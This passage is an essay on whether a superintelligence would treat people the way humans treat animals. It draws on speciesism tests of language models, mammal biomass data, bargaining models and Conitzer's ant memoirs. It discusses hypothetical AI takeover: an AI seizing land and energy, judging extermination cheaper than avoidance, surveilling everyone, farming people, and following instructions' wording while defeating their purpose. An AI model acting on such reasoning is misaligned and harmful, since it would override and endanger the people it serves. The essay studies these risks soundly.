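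People often reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI's mind would not be so alien. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and reward them for answers people approve of. A superintelligence descended from these models might pick up some human concern for weaker beings. Some forum commenters suggest that it might care about people roughly as much as people would care about saving a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from extinction.

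But human writing also records how people treat animals. In October 2026 Lindsey Soffes, an animal advocate, argued in Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* that AI is inheriting the idea that greater intelligence entitles a being to use others, and could apply it to people. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) describes how AI would inherit such ideas. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, so they reproduce the euphemisms people use about animals and the habit of denying that animals have minds.

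*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested AI models for speciesism, which is discrimination against animals because of their species. Most models did not judge speciesist statements to be morally wrong. The models often accepted or expanded on harmful statements about pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused to do so for cats, dogs or dolphins. On a standard psychological scale, though, most models scored slightly less speciesist than the average human participant.

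These results only weakly support Soffes's fear. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, so a model that protects dogs but not pigs has learned which animals people like, rather than a rule that the clever may use the less clever. People rank themselves above all of these animals, and an AI that copied the whole ranking would put people first. Soffes would be right if an AI kept the human habit of ranking beings but put itself at the top, and we can't learn whether it would from a questionnaire about pigs. An AI trained on human writing is therefore more likely to care about people than a mind that has nothing to do with them, but nobody knows how much more likely.

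### Pets and protected wildlife are exceptions

Most comparisons between AI and animal keepers use pets, zoo animals or famous wild species. Bouneffouf and colleagues, who proposed the Shepherd Test, cast their net wider and include experimentation and consumption. Consumption accounts for far more animals than companionship does. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated the combined weight of all living mammals:

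| | Million tonnes | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | – |
| Humans | 390 | – |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 | 20 to 80 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 13 to 38 |

The world's dogs, including strays, weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). If livestock weigh 630 million tonnes, marine mammals 40 million, and wild land mammals and dogs 20 million each, then livestock make up about 89% of the weight of non-human mammals. Pets and wild mammals make up the other 11%, and many of the wild ones have no protection.

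Weight is a crude measure. A cow counts for far more than a rabbit, and weight doesn't indicate how people treat either animal. The wild figures are also uncertain, because researchers have global counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and used a model to estimate the rest. Still, Our World in Data concludes that on any reasonable assumptions, wild mammals would make up well under 10% of the total weight of mammals, including humans.

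People have also greatly reduced the number of wild animals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reports that about half of all land mammal species weighing over 40 kg died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, partly because of people. It estimates that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen about sixfold since then. Much of the loss is recent. A Weizmann Institute press release gives the total weight as about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and 60 million today.

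Counting extinctions can miss losses like these. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have died out. A keeper that cared for species rather than individual animals could therefore claim to have saved about 98% of them. If the human population fell by 70%, about 2.4 billion people would remain, and humanity would be in no danger of extinction.

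IUCN NL's *First 1,000 fungi on IUCN Red List reveal growing threats* lists 47,187 of the 169,420 assessed species, or 28%, as threatened, though biologists don't choose species for assessment at random. NDTV's *New IUCN Red List reveals 48,646 species now at risk of extinction*, which covers a later update, reports that 61% of bird species are declining. The July 2026 update added 15 animals to the extinct list, including six mammals, but Artensterben notes that most disappeared decades ago.

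Most farmers keep livestock for use rather than out of care, so livestock farming doesn't change the evidence about how caring keepers behave. It does count against assuming that a stronger and cleverer party will usually care about a weaker one. Farm animals are also a poor guide to the human future under a superintelligence. People feed billions of them for meat and milk, but an AI that could do without human work would have no similar reason to keep people, as Butler saw. Wild animals that people have no need to keep are a closer comparison, and most of their losses came from people who wanted their land or bodies and didn't hate them.

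### People can speak

Zoos needed decades of research to find out what a pacing polar bear might lack, whereas a person in the same enclosure could have told them immediately. People can also explain why they want something, say how much risk they would accept to get it, and suggest a compromise the keeper hadn't considered. So one of the main excuses for overriding animals, that nobody can ask them, doesn't apply to people.

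However, a keeper may hear an objection and ignore it, as Uganda did with the Batwa. And if a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into accepting almost any arrangement, people's agreement would be no better evidence that the arrangement was good for them than the calm of a fox bred to be tame. Speech protects people best if the AI refrains from using its full powers of persuasion, or if people can discuss its proposals without it.

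Speech also makes bargaining possible, but a bargainer needs something to offer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that an AI is greedy, doesn't share human aims and is stronger than people, then identifies conditions under which the AI would still gain by taking less. If there are several such AIs and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much will drive away the people it takes from. If people are trapped with one AI, it still does best to leave them part of what they make. People could also threaten to produce only enough to survive on. A patient AI would then pay in advance for the goods it would otherwise have stolen.

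To see why patience matters, suppose that people can produce a yearly surplus worth 10 units to the AI, and that they stop if it takes everything:

- if the AI seizes the whole surplus, it gets 10 units once
- if it takes 4 units a year, it has 12 after three years, and the income continues

But suppose robots could produce the same 10 units at a cost of 1. If people went on strike, the AI would lose at most 1 unit a year by replacing them, so it would never pay them more than that. The bargaining argument is sound while people make something the AI can't easily get elsewhere, but it offers little comfort about a superintelligence that is better than people at almost everything.

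### Do unequal powers usually settle down?

An argument on internet forums makes a broader claim about self-interest. It holds that beings with conflicting aims rarely destroy or enslave one another, even when one is much stronger, and that a powerful AI with its own goals would probably do one of these instead:

- *Cooperate.* Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The monkeys seem to gain protection from other predators, and the wolves catch rodents more easily. People similarly protect bees because bees pollinate crops.
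- *Avoid people.* Jellyfish and swimmers can hurt each other, but people find it easier to swim somewhere else than to exterminate jellyfish.
- *Ignore people.* Hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

On this view, a superintelligence could destroy people more easily than people could destroy jellyfish, but its greater ability would also make it easier to cooperate with people or keep away from them, so there is no reason to expect disaster to become more likely.

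This is partly right. Arthropods, such as insects and crustaceans, make up about half of the total weight of animals in Bar-On and colleagues' estimates, and people ignore most of them. But counting only today's relationships understates the danger, because it leaves out the species that people have already wiped out. It also gives too much weight to animals that live in places people don't want. People resemble large land mammals more than plankton, because they occupy dry land and use a lot of energy, and an AI could want that land and energy for factories and computers. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals together now weigh about a seventh of what they did before the great extinctions.

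The claim about ability has a gap too. Destroying a nuisance is a single expense, while avoiding it costs something every year. Suppose that destruction costs an AI 100 units and avoidance costs 2 units a year:

- over 30 years, avoidance costs 60, so it is cheaper
- over 1,000 years, avoidance costs 2,000, so destruction is cheaper

If greater ability cut all these losses to a tenth, the comparison would have the same result in each case. The result depends on how far ahead the AI plans, and a machine that expects to last for thousands of years may plan much further ahead than people do. An AI that cared about people would count their deaths as an enormous loss, so this calculation wouldn't apply to it. But then its care would protect them, rather than the general tendency of unequal powers to make peace.

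In the forum argument, domestication also counts as a good outcome. An AI might, on this account, "farm" people in case they proved useful later, and their lives could be comfortable, since Bengal cats no longer have to look for food. So even if the argument succeeded, it would show that people will survive but not that they will be free.

### A keeper with fewer shortages

Much of the control in the animal cases comes from shortages. Contraception would be a huge task in Kruger, and zoos run short of enclosures. A superintelligence might have far more land, money and knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in discussing conservation by setting aside cases in which people sacrifice nature for another goal, since better technology might let people have both. They base their argument on the species and habits that people would not want to preserve even if doing so required no sacrifice.

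Forum writers often illustrate how little an AI might have to give up to preserve people with the example of an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. For someone worth $5 billion, the same share of their fortune would be a little over $2. Pessimists reply that billionaires don't hand $2 to every stranger who would like it. Optimists answer that billionaires do give to charity, and that humanity would be a single well-known cause rather than one of millions of strangers. The optimists have the stronger argument if the AI cares about people even slightly, but the small size of the share doesn't help if it doesn't care about them.

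The way of preserving people that uses the fewest resources may also be one they would hate. One suggestion is that an AI could store digital copies of everyone and rebuild them when it was convenient, which a keeper that cared only a little about people might consider generous.

Abundance could also increase control, because shortages limit keepers as well as animals. Nobody monitors the frogs at the Oostvaardersplassen, and most wild animals never see a vet. A superintelligence could watch every person all day and treat anything it considered a problem. It would have fewer reasons to restrict people than a park authority has to restrict elephants, but no shortage would stop it from acting on minor ones. Whether people benefited from its wealth would depend on how much it valued leaving them alone.

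Some shortages might also return. If people chose to have large families, even a very rich keeper might eventually have to consider limits, because a population that grows by 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times as large in 1,000 years.

### People are more dangerous than elephants

People could build a second superintelligence, which gives an AI a reason for control that Kruger's managers never had. An elephant can break a fence or kill a ranger, but it can't create another park authority. The human record with dangerous animals is not encouraging either. Yudkowsky and Soares mention malaria mosquitoes, which kill half a million children a year, as a species people might prefer to eliminate.

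A keeper can often remove a danger without controlling the rest of an animal's life. People can avoid malaria by sleeping under nets, and geneticists are trying to produce mosquitoes that can't carry it. An AI worried about rivals could watch the few factories that make the most advanced computer chips without needing to regulate what people ate or how many children they had. Engineered diseases would be harder to control so narrowly, because a small laboratory might be enough to make one.

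The danger from rivals would probably also shrink. A second superintelligence might be a serious threat if people built it a month after the first. If the first had been expanding for a century, a rival that started with a few buildings full of computers would be far behind. An AI that restricted people only because it feared rivals could therefore loosen the restrictions later. Controls on animals that were meant to be temporary have often lasted, but usually because the danger remained, as it has for condors.

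### People design the AI

Perhaps the most hopeful difference is that people have some influence over what an AI will want, whereas elephants had no say in what park managers would be like. For example, developers could try to build an AI that respected a person's refusal even when it thought the person was making a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that cared about flourishing human lives would let people live them, but say that nobody yet knows how to make such an AI.

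The difference in origin also has a drawback. People and elephants are both mammals, so a ranger who sees an elephant stand over her dead calf can guess at what she feels. An AI might have no feelings of its own to guess from. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual way but has no access to what it is like to be human. A dog's owner knows what hunger is like from having been hungry, but such an AI would have to learn it from descriptions.

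Conitzer's main argument is that a superintelligence would have options people have never imagined, so they couldn't say in advance which ones they wanted. This difficulty would remain even if developers could make an AI do whatever they specified. Since nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans, who follow a different rule in each.

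| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Perform only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die of one |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and let it spread |
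| Give information but never act | They can warn of predators but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they know, but only in ways the ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Protect the ants by any means that leaves the Ant Hill unchanged | They put other planets to work defending the ants, which can never leave Earth |
| Work out what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council has some ants accelerated to near the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop |

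The anteater farms resemble the familiar worry that an AI will follow the wording of an instruction but defeat its purpose. Unlike the people in the usual stories, though, the ants can't see afterwards what they should have said, because they have no concept of a farm. The ants' wishes get the most respect in the last memoir, but Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what an ant would want from space travel, since an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant. The same problem arises when an owner asks whether a dog would consent to neutering.

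The ants are a poor model for choices whose outcomes people can understand. An ant can't ask for an antifungal, but a patient who knows nothing about fungi can ask a doctor to cure an infection, and can find out what the treatment will feel like and what might go wrong. People can approve an outcome they understand even if the method is beyond them, so a superintelligence that had to get approval for outcomes could do far more for people than the humans in the fifth memoir could do for the ants. The analogy is much stronger when the outcome itself is beyond human concepts, because people's approval or refusal would then mean little.

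How often that would happen depends on how much people can understand. Conitzer considers whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough time and help, but he isn't confident that they could. He notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery. That example is less discouraging than it sounds, because engineers who can't picture an electron's behaviour still design reliable electronics, and other people can decide whether to buy a phone without understanding the physics behind it.

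Conitzer also suggests that people might feel more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligence if there are moral facts for it to discover. But the right thing to do might not be good for people. In his example, a superintelligence finds that it ought to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards.

A caring AI could instead avoid any option it couldn't explain to people. People would then miss some benefits, perhaps very large ones, much as the ants in the sixth memoir never see another planet. Conitzer allows that people might settle for this. Unlike the ants, they could at least know they were missing something, and could ask the AI from time to time to try explaining it again.
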